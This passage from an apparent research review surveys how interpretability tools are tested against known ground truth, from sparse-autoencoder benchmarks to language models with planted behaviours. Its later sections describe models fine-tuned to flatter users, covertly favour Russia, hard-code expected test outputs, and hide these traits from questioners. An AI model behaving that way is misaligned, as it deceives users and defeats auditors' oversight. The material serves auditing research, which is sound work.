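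They then made the feature frequencies uneven, as they are in real text. The most common features occurred in about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally. With this distribution, the most frequent 8 per cent of the features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE that finds only the most frequent 8 per cent has therefore found the directions for more than half of the feature occurrences in the activations, which makes its explained variance less surprising. A researcher using that SAE to look for a rare feature would still probably not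 find it.

An SAE with lower reconstruction error can even recover fewer features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the toy network that kept 22 features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE with 13 active latents had an average reconstruction error of 0.0003 and recovered 11 per cent of the features. With four active latents the error was 34 times larger, but the SAE recovered every feature in all three runs. SAEs with a sparsity penalty showed the same trend, from 15 per cent recovery with the weakest penalty to 77 per cent with the strongest. The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. This is probably because the activations have only eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use more than eight latents at a time can rebuild almost any activation from almost any set of directions.

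The same thing may have happened in a larger experiment. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the features at a threshold of 0.95. Depending on the settings, the median feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more usual optimisation method did no better.

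Plascencia's SAEs were hardly sparse, however. Inputs contained at most eight features on average but activated between about 75 and 120 latents, counting even minute activations, so the active latents outnumbered the dimensions. The result therefore applies mainly to SAEs whose penalty fails to make them sparse. The experiment was meant to find out when SAEs merge features, as with "French writing about food" in the restaurant example, so it included features that occurred only together with a particular other feature. In theory, the best possible solution merges such a pair, at least when there are only two features, but none of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent. Training had apparently not reached that solution.

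Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with more of the structure they expect in a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features are arranged in 128 trees. Within a tree, a feature can occur only if its parent does, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog. Siblings cannot occur together, just as one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. The most frequent feature occurs in 40 per cent of inputs and the least frequent in 0.05 per cent.

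To make an activation, the generator draws one random number per feature, with weak correlations between them, and switches on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. It then switches off any feature whose parent is absent and keeps only one of any competing siblings. Finally, it draws a strength for each remaining feature, scales a child's strength by its parent's, and adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength. An average activation contains 34 features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs always to have fewer latents than the language model has features.

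Matryoshka SAEs found the best latents on this benchmark, with an F1 score of up to 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised probes, which learn from the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was linearly readable and the SAEs missed some of it. Raising the number of active latents improved the SAEs' recall but reduced their precision.

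Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had low MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit. Its MCC and F1 scores fell, so a researcher who could see only explained variance would have mistaken the change for an improvement. The method was evidently using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions.

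In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes leaving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to work on the benchmark with only occasional guidance. Claude raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that the highest achievable MCC with 4,096 latents is about 0.87, based on a decoder trained on the true feature strengths.

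One of Claude's changes adapted a method from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. After a first estimate of the strengths, the encoder computes what the reconstruction still lacks and corrects the estimate once. More than three rounds of correction raised explained variance but made the latents track the true features less closely. In early trials on real language models, the new encoder either seemed to fail or made no clear difference, and Chanin suspects that Claude had partly tuned the SAE to this one artificial data set. The features in a synthetic benchmark are independent of the SAE, but if someone repeatedly adjusts the SAE's design to suit the benchmark, part of its score can still come from the benchmark's peculiarities.

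### Testing the scores against known features

Researchers evaluating SAEs on a language model have to rely on scores that don't require knowing the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the scores in SAEBench with three tests. The first measures how much a score changes when only the random seed changes. The second tracks the scores as SAEs train on a real language model, and the third compares the scores with feature recovery on synthetic data.

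Two of the six scores did badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test with the male professors and female nurses. The researcher zeroes the N latents most associated with gender, and the score is the share of the lost accuracy that the biased classifier regains on balanced biographies:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

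If the biased classifier is 60 per cent accurate, an unbiased one is 90 per cent accurate, and zeroing the latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75 per cent, SCR is 0.5.

In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher zeroes the N latents that matter most to the classifier for one of four professions, say nurses. The profession's score is the accuracy this classifier loses minus the average accuracy lost by the other three classifiers. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose two on average, the score for nurses is 0.18. The final TPP score is the average over the professions. N is usually 10 for both SCR and TPP, but SAEBench reports results for N up to 500. Both metrics use labels from people, so neither is purely self-derived.

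To measure noise, Chanin scored a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. (The factor is √2, because both scores are noisy, times 2.78, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.) For TPP with ten latents, this threshold is about 0.04, which is more than the score itself. For sparse probing with one latent it is 0.035, so a gap like the 0.03 between trained SAEs and the frozen decoder would mean little if Korznikov and colleagues had not averaged three runs.

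For the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued. With the usual ten zeroed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. These declines are suspicious because they imply that training made the SAEs worse. But nobody can check directly whether the SAEs were getting better. Although their reconstructions improved, Bal's toy experiment shows that better reconstruction alone guarantees nothing about features.

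Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, three times each, to imitate the small comparisons researchers usually make. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Nine of the other scores ranked a different version first in each of the three training runs. A researcher who trained each version once and picked the best by one of these nine scores would in effect be choosing by random seed.

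The third test used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, in five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin replaced the labels in each metric with the known features. Sparse probing tests for single features, such as feature 1,347, and for combinations of features, since a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of four professions, and SCR uses pairs of features from different family trees. Chanin calculated each score's rank correlation with the MCC. This correlation is 1 if both measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

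The table combines the three tests. The second and third columns come from the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and the fourth comes from the four SAEs of different designs. The last column comes from the synthetic data and covers features that the SAEs should be able to track.

| Score | Average over five seeds | Smallest reliable difference | Change during training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
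| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | Rises | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Rises | Not testable |
| RAVEL, disentangling part | 0.706 | 0.004 | Rises | Not testable |

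Sparse probing performed best. It correlated with the MCC at 0.76 with four latents, and as high as 0.87 for combinations of features with 16 latents. For single features too rare for the SAE to track, the correlation was weak, as it should be. However, single-feature accuracy with 16 latents made it hard to tell good SAEs from mediocre ones, because it was above 99 per cent for nearly every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

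It is also odd that sparse probing correlates with the MCC, because sparse probing does not use the latents' directions, which the MCC measures. Chanin demonstrated this on a real SAE by shuffling the decoder so that each latent added another latent's direction. Sparse probing scored 0.857 instead of 0.858, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. SCR and TPP fell almost to zero, and RAVEL's disentangling score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The correlation between sparse probing and the MCC must therefore depend on the encoder and decoder improving together, as they normally do in training, and would not hold for a method that changed only the decoder.

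At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the MCC, and a correlation of −0.69 with the F1 score. TPP also tracked the MCC better when Chanin computed it on features that the SAEs were too small to represent. These results are another reason to discount the earlier comparison in which an untrained language model scored higher than a trained one on TPP.

SCR looked acceptable when it zeroed ten latents, but its correlation with SAE quality turned negative at 50 and reached −0.64 at 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. Even with ten latents zeroed, SCR ranked this dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so the other nine that SCR zeroes are mostly unrelated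 to that attribute, and the classifier may need them. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as it zeroes more latents.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, in which features occurred more often, less often, or with more variable strengths. SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants, which Chanin counts as a further failure. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with five items a rank correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction occurs by chance 8 per cent of the time. Sparse probing's correlation fell to 0.00 on one variant, which Chanin attributes to the unusual pattern of MCC values there. TPP did better on all three variants than on the main data set, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.77 once the panel included the degraded SAEs and the perfect dictionary.

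Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, and prefers a version of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled data sets instead of five. The evidence for this advice is strongest for SCR with many latents zeroed, where the score fails on the full set of 35 SAEs and also falls during training. The case against TPP at its usual setting is based as much on its noise as on the synthetic data.

Two important scores have not been tested on synthetic activations. The automated interpretability score requires passages of text for a language model to read, but a synthetic feature is only a direction with no associated text. RAVEL, the causal editing test on cities and their attributes, requires a language model whose answers can change. Both scores had little noise in the relevant versions and rose during training, but Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of the latents could also be stable and discriminating.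 Nobody has used synthetic activations to show that SAEs with more correct latents get higher automated interpretability scores.

### Validating the effective-feature count

The effective-feature count F uses no outside information, so a check against known features is particularly useful. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks of the 2022 kind, each squeezing 20 features into five neurons. They varied the probability that a feature was absent from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, so the networks had very different amounts of superposition. They first measured superposition directly from each network's weights. Then they trained an SAE with 40 latents on the activations and calculated F from the SAE alone, as they would have to for a real network.

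The two results had a correlation of 0.94 across the networks. An older measure, based on the size of the weights, did as well as F when Bereska and colleagues applied it to the toy networks themselves, but it failed on the SAEs' weights, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron when the correct values were 1 to 4. F became less accurate when the sparsity penalty was extreme, and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or so large that several latents shared one feature.

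A correlation of 0.94 supports using F to rank networks by how much superposition they contain. It is weaker evidence that F gives the right count, because F could be consistently too high or too low and still have the same correlation. The 100 networks also covered almost the whole range from dense to extremely sparse features. A high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among networks that differ only slightly.

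### Whether synthetic results apply to real networks

All these experiments assume that a feature is a fixed direction and that an activation is a sum of such directions. Real networks may break this assumption, for instance with features that lie on a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. They argue that the benchmark still sets a lower bound, because SAEs are designed for linear features, and a design that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to work on a language model.

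This argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, and they may well be. Random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. In SynthSAEBench, a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would produce about that much overlap. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the cosine is about 0.35. An SAE that fails to separate features in 100 dimensions could still separate them in a layer with 2,304.

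The argument is more convincing for the scores than for the SAEs. If a score ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones on simple data, more complicated data are unlikely to fix the problem. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a score may track linear features well and still miss whatever else a language model contains. Chanin accepts this limit even for sparse probing.

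Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their benchmark reproduces patterns from real language models, where Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction and Matching Pursuit SAEs do badly despite good reconstruction. But the evidence from language models here is largely SAEBench scores, which Chanin's audit uses the synthetic benchmark to judge. The finding that supervised probes beat SAEs supports the benchmark better, because researchers have also found it on labelled text.

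The benchmark omits a property of real activations that can leave many of an SAE's latents dead before training starts. A dead latent is one that never fires. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, while 72 per cent were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. They found that in some layers a few dimensions have a large, nearly constant value on every input. If a latent's encoder direction points away from that constant part, the latent receives a strongly negative value on every input, so it can't fire.

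They measured the problem as γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Before training, the share of latents that can never rise above zero should be about

Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and the constant 4.26 applies to a test on 100,000 inputs. For γ = 1 the formula gives practically no dead latents, and for γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it gives 39 per cent. In TopK SAEs, many other latents die because they never rank among the strongest.

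Simon and colleagues first generated synthetic activations with different values of γ, and the share of dead latents followed the formula closely. They then tested 454 combinations of real models and layers, where γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths of the first kind and 0.89 with deaths in TopK SAEs. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. The synthetic result therefore applies to real networks. They could check this because anyone can count the dead latents in a real SAE, whereas nobody can yet count how many of a language model's features an SAE has recovered.

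## Networks trained to contain a known circuit, rule or behaviour

Researchers can use synthetic activations to test whether a method finds the right directions, but these activations don't lead to any output. To test a method meant to explain how a network reaches its answers, researchers need a network whose workings they already know, but for a long time they mostly used networks whose workings they had inferred.

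Researchers had identified by hand a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the park, and John gave the ball to", where the right answer is "Mary". This circuit was a standard test case for programs that search for circuits automatically, which were scored on how much of it they recovered. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that such a circuit isn't ground truth, because it doesn't fully account for what the network does. Scoring against it penalises programs for finding real components the researchers missed and rewards them for repeating the researchers' mistakes.

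### Compiling a program into a network

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training.

One of their programs calculates the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler graphs the program's two steps, which are checking whether each token is an x and averaging the results over the positions so far. It lists every value each step can produce and translates the steps into ready-made attention and feed-forward blocks. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions at right angles to all the others, and writes out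 the weights. The finished network's activations have 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds whether the token is an x, and one holds the running share.

Every dimension of this network has a label that is correct by construction. But the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and it has no superposition. Lindner and colleagues themselves treat passing tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

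They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to do the compression, penalising both wrong outputs and layer outputs that differed from the compiled network's. The program that counts x's still worked with six dimensions. A program that sorts numbers also gave almost perfect answers after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled network's. The compiled network had stored each number's place in the sorted list as a category, with a separate dimension for each place, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity. The labels therefore no longer described the compressed network's internals, although its behaviour was still known.

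### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted trained networks whose internals were still known. They began with a program, usually one compiled by Tracr, and assigned each of its steps to a component of a new transformer, such as an attention head. They then trained the transformer with interchange interventions, which replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another.

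In the program that counts x's, the final answer for "xacx" is 1/2. If we keep this input but copy the answers to "is this token an x?" from a run on "aacx", the program's final answer changes to 1/4. The transformer has to make the same change when the activation of the assigned component comes from its own run on "aacx". For a program H, a network N, and two inputs b and s, the training loss is

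Σ Loss(H(b, v ← s), N(b, π(v) ← s)),

where v ← s means that the variable v takes the value it has on input s, and π(v) is the component assigned to v.

This loss, which other researchers had proposed earlier, has a gap. It never touches components outside the circuit, so the network can satisfy it and still do part of the work elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second term,

Σ Loss(y, N(b, u ← s)),

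where u is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct output for b. Swapping such a component must leave the answer unchanged. In networks trained without this term, several outside components affected the output. With it, their effect was close to zero.

These circuits are well established, though some doubt remains. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but some outside components also mattered when they set activations to zero. Zeroing is an unreliable test because it can put a network in a state that no input would produce. Even so, they accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct. The second term also allows an outside component to add the same constant on every input.

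The collection contains 86 small networks, one of which follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the others to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on connections between components and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its answers. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, uses gradients to estimate the effect of intervening on each connection, and a slower variant, EAP-IG, combines gradients from several points for a better estimate. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

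ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equally good on hand-made circuits. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. The training had left these networks with very small gradients, which may have hurt the performance of methods that rely on gradients. How the circuit was planted could therefore have affected the ranking.

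### Known circuits and faithful circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models as well as on one network trained to follow a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so for those they measured how well each circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour. They kept the connections in the circuit, replaced everything else with activations from an altered sentence, and calculated

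f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 when nothing is kept, f is 0.75. They repeated this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and took the average distance between f and 1. This distance is a self-derived score, because it compares the circuit with the model's own output.

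The table gives results for the Mary-and-John task. Higher is better for the known circuit, and lower is better for the distances.

| Method | Known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact intervention on each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
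| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with varied activations does well on both kinds of score, but results for other methods differ sharply between the two. Exact intervention had the best distance on GPT-2 and the worst result on the known circuit, where it tended to rank connections outside the circuit above those inside. Information flow routes, which looks for similarity between one component's output and the next one's input, barely beat random scores on Qwen-2.5 but did as well as one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit.

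Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures of exact intervention. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, although removing several at once may have a different effect. How well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour may also be a poor measure of whether it is the true circuit, or results from one small, specially trained network may not apply to ordinary ones. Tests on a single known circuit can't show which of these explanations apply.

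Neither comparison provides much evidence about sparse dictionaries. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out because each of their networks performs one small task and has too few features for a meaningful test. MIB's circuit track doesn't include SAEs either, though a separate track tests them on individual variables.

### Planting a decision rule

Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a fully featured language model. Researchers who want to test tools on language models therefore plant something less complete, such as a rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow decision trees chosen in advance, whereas a surrogate tree is fitted to a network that has already been trained.

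The benchmark addresses a common flaw in tests of interpretability tools. If an investigator with access to an SAE works out a model's hidden rule but could have learned it by asking the model, the success doesn't show whether the SAE helped. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they control it by deciding in advance what a model will reply when asked for its reasons.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no in one of three scenarios, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each input lists ten fields, for example the car's colour and horsepower. For each copy they drew a random tree with a depth between one and four. A tree of depth three uses three of the ten fields and tests all three on every path. The copies fall into three equal groups:

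- One group learned only the decisions. When asked for a reason, these models mostly produce nothing useful.
- The second group also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- The third group learned to give a false reason, taken from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one.

For each fine-tuned model, Zhong and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.1 ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from these, and a second language model applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those inputs on which the rule gave the same decision as the fine-tuned model.

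### How much inside access can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the examples, the stated reason and the new input. If the stated reason gives the whole rule, that rule and the new input determine the decision, so I is zero and no tool can help.

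When I isn't zero, the limit is loose. A gain of five percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, less than a hundredth of a bit. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor. A real language model can overlook something in the ten examples, and a tool may then help by pointing it out.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of about two points.

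| Information besides the ten examples | No reason given | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. In the other two groups, the gradient-based tools improved on the ten examples alone by roughly three to five points. Gradients measure how much the balance between yes and no would shift if the representation of a field changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. The remaining tools added almost nothing. These included the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into the words the model would predict from it, and circuit tracing,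 which maps how latents influence one another. Zhong and colleagues tried multiple variants of SAEs and several of the other methods and reported the best of each, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

GPT-5.1 might have got part of the gain from gradients without them, by making better use of the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with those examples. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it knows that the rule is a tree. It scored 77.1 per cent when models gave no reason and 78.5 per cent when they gave false reasons, close to the results for gradients.

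Gradients have a clearer advantage in identifying which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the fields named in each written rule with those in the planted tree. For models that gave no reason, relevance patching scored 78.4 per cent, the voting program 68.0, and GPT-5.1 with the examples alone 61.6. A method that names the right fields can still get the thresholds or the answer at the end of each branch wrong. A tree of depth four has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. At that depth, every method's accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent.

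Zhong and colleagues then gave the problem to an AI research agent, Claude Code, which tested 78 variants in about 25 hours. The best variant was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Reading the input or the decision

To find out why tools with full access to the activations added so little, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' raw output. For 80 models in the car scenario, they converted each tool's output into an importance score for each of five fields, then investigated what made the scores vary.

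If a tool always gives colour a score of 8 and brand a score of 2, whatever rule the model follows, the field's identity explains all the variance in the scores, and they contain no information about the model's decisions. If the tool instead gives 8 to every field in the model's rule and 2 to every other field, whether a field is in the rule explains all the variance. These two effects can be separated because each model has its own random tree, so the same field is in some models' rules and not in others.

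The table shows the percentage of variance that each factor explains. The percentages for the second and third factors include only variance that the earlier factors don't explain.

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradients | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE latents, unweighted | 10.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
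| SAE latents, chosen by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The logit lens mostly registered which field was in the input. Every model has to represent all ten fields to read the input, so a tool that detects what information a network carries, rather than what it uses, will report colour whether or not colour affects the decision. Relevance patching largely tracked which information the network used.

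The result for SAEs is harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by adding up the latents whose written descriptions mention it, so poor descriptions would lower the score even if the latents were good. The dictionaries also came from GemmaScope, a published collection that predates the planted rules. If fine-tuning created a new direction for "buy this car", these dictionaries could have no latent for it. The experiment fairly tests what an auditor would get from an existing SAE, but an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might do better.

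Pando's trees are also known in a weaker sense than InterpBench's circuits. Zhong and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the models contain decision trees. A model that outputs yes only for cars that are both red and recent could check the colour first, check the year first, or add up evidence for both, and still give the same outputs. A tool that reported one of these procedures could be right even if the planted tree had a different order. The tree is therefore a good reference for which fields affect the decision, but not for how the model computes it.

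### Planting a behaviour

Auditors of language models usually look for tendencies that are vaguer than a tree over ten fields. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 such tendencies in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters its users, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is sceptical of AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

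Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models readily disclosed their behaviour, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method trained the models to imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

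The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find after some kinds of training than after others. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, but in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing.

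The effect of tools that read or alter activations also varied between groups of models. In the easiest group, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but on models trained with penalties they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. The best tool overall, which needed no access to the target's internals, used a second language model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue. It raised the success rate across all models from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent.

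SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped in particular cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in eight, and the active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. The agent did better still with three other tools, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

A run can fail even when the tool works. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The planted behaviours also don't cover every correct answer. Llama may have had odd habits before the experiment, and an agent that correctly reported one got no credit.

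### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

A more general objection is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such marks in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, for example to believe false facts about baking (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

Their method compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the planted behaviour and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then added a multiple of this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about methods of baking cakes.

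An AI agent that saw results like these identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time. Consistent with this, removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. It made two of the three models they tested slightly better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

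When Minder and colleagues applied the method to models with broad training for chat, it found little or no trace. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting the overfitting, and could fail on behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training. They recommended mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In their experiments with false facts, adding an equal amount of unrelated text stopped their agent from reliably identifying the subject, although sometimes the model also learned the false facts less well.

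*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined this more systematically. A model that shows a behaviour more often is easier to catch, whatever its internals look like. AuditBench didn't hold that frequency constant, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to make models with the same planted quirk display it at nearly the same rate. The quirks were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, and the models had only about a billion parameters.

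Success still varied widely with how a model had learned its quirk. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for directly trained models, but 16.3 per cent of the time for models that had learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of a directly trained model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the imitators saw only a teacher's fairly ordinary replies and not the unnatural training texts. Quirks added to a model's original post-training data, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a habit, were also among the hardest to find.

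Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had hoped. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The rankings of training methods also changed between quirks and between base models, so a good result on one model with a planted quirk is weak evidence about another.

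The objection weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on a simple planted rule are unlikely to cope with a real audit. This is plausible when planting makes a behaviour easier to find. But InterpBench's tiny gradients suggest that planting can also make a network harder for a particular kind of method to analyse, so even a failure on a planted model needs checking against ordinary models.

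### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues scored interpretability tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. They gave language models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising responses. An AI agent then edited the prompt in five to 15 ways and measured how often the surprising behaviour still occurred.

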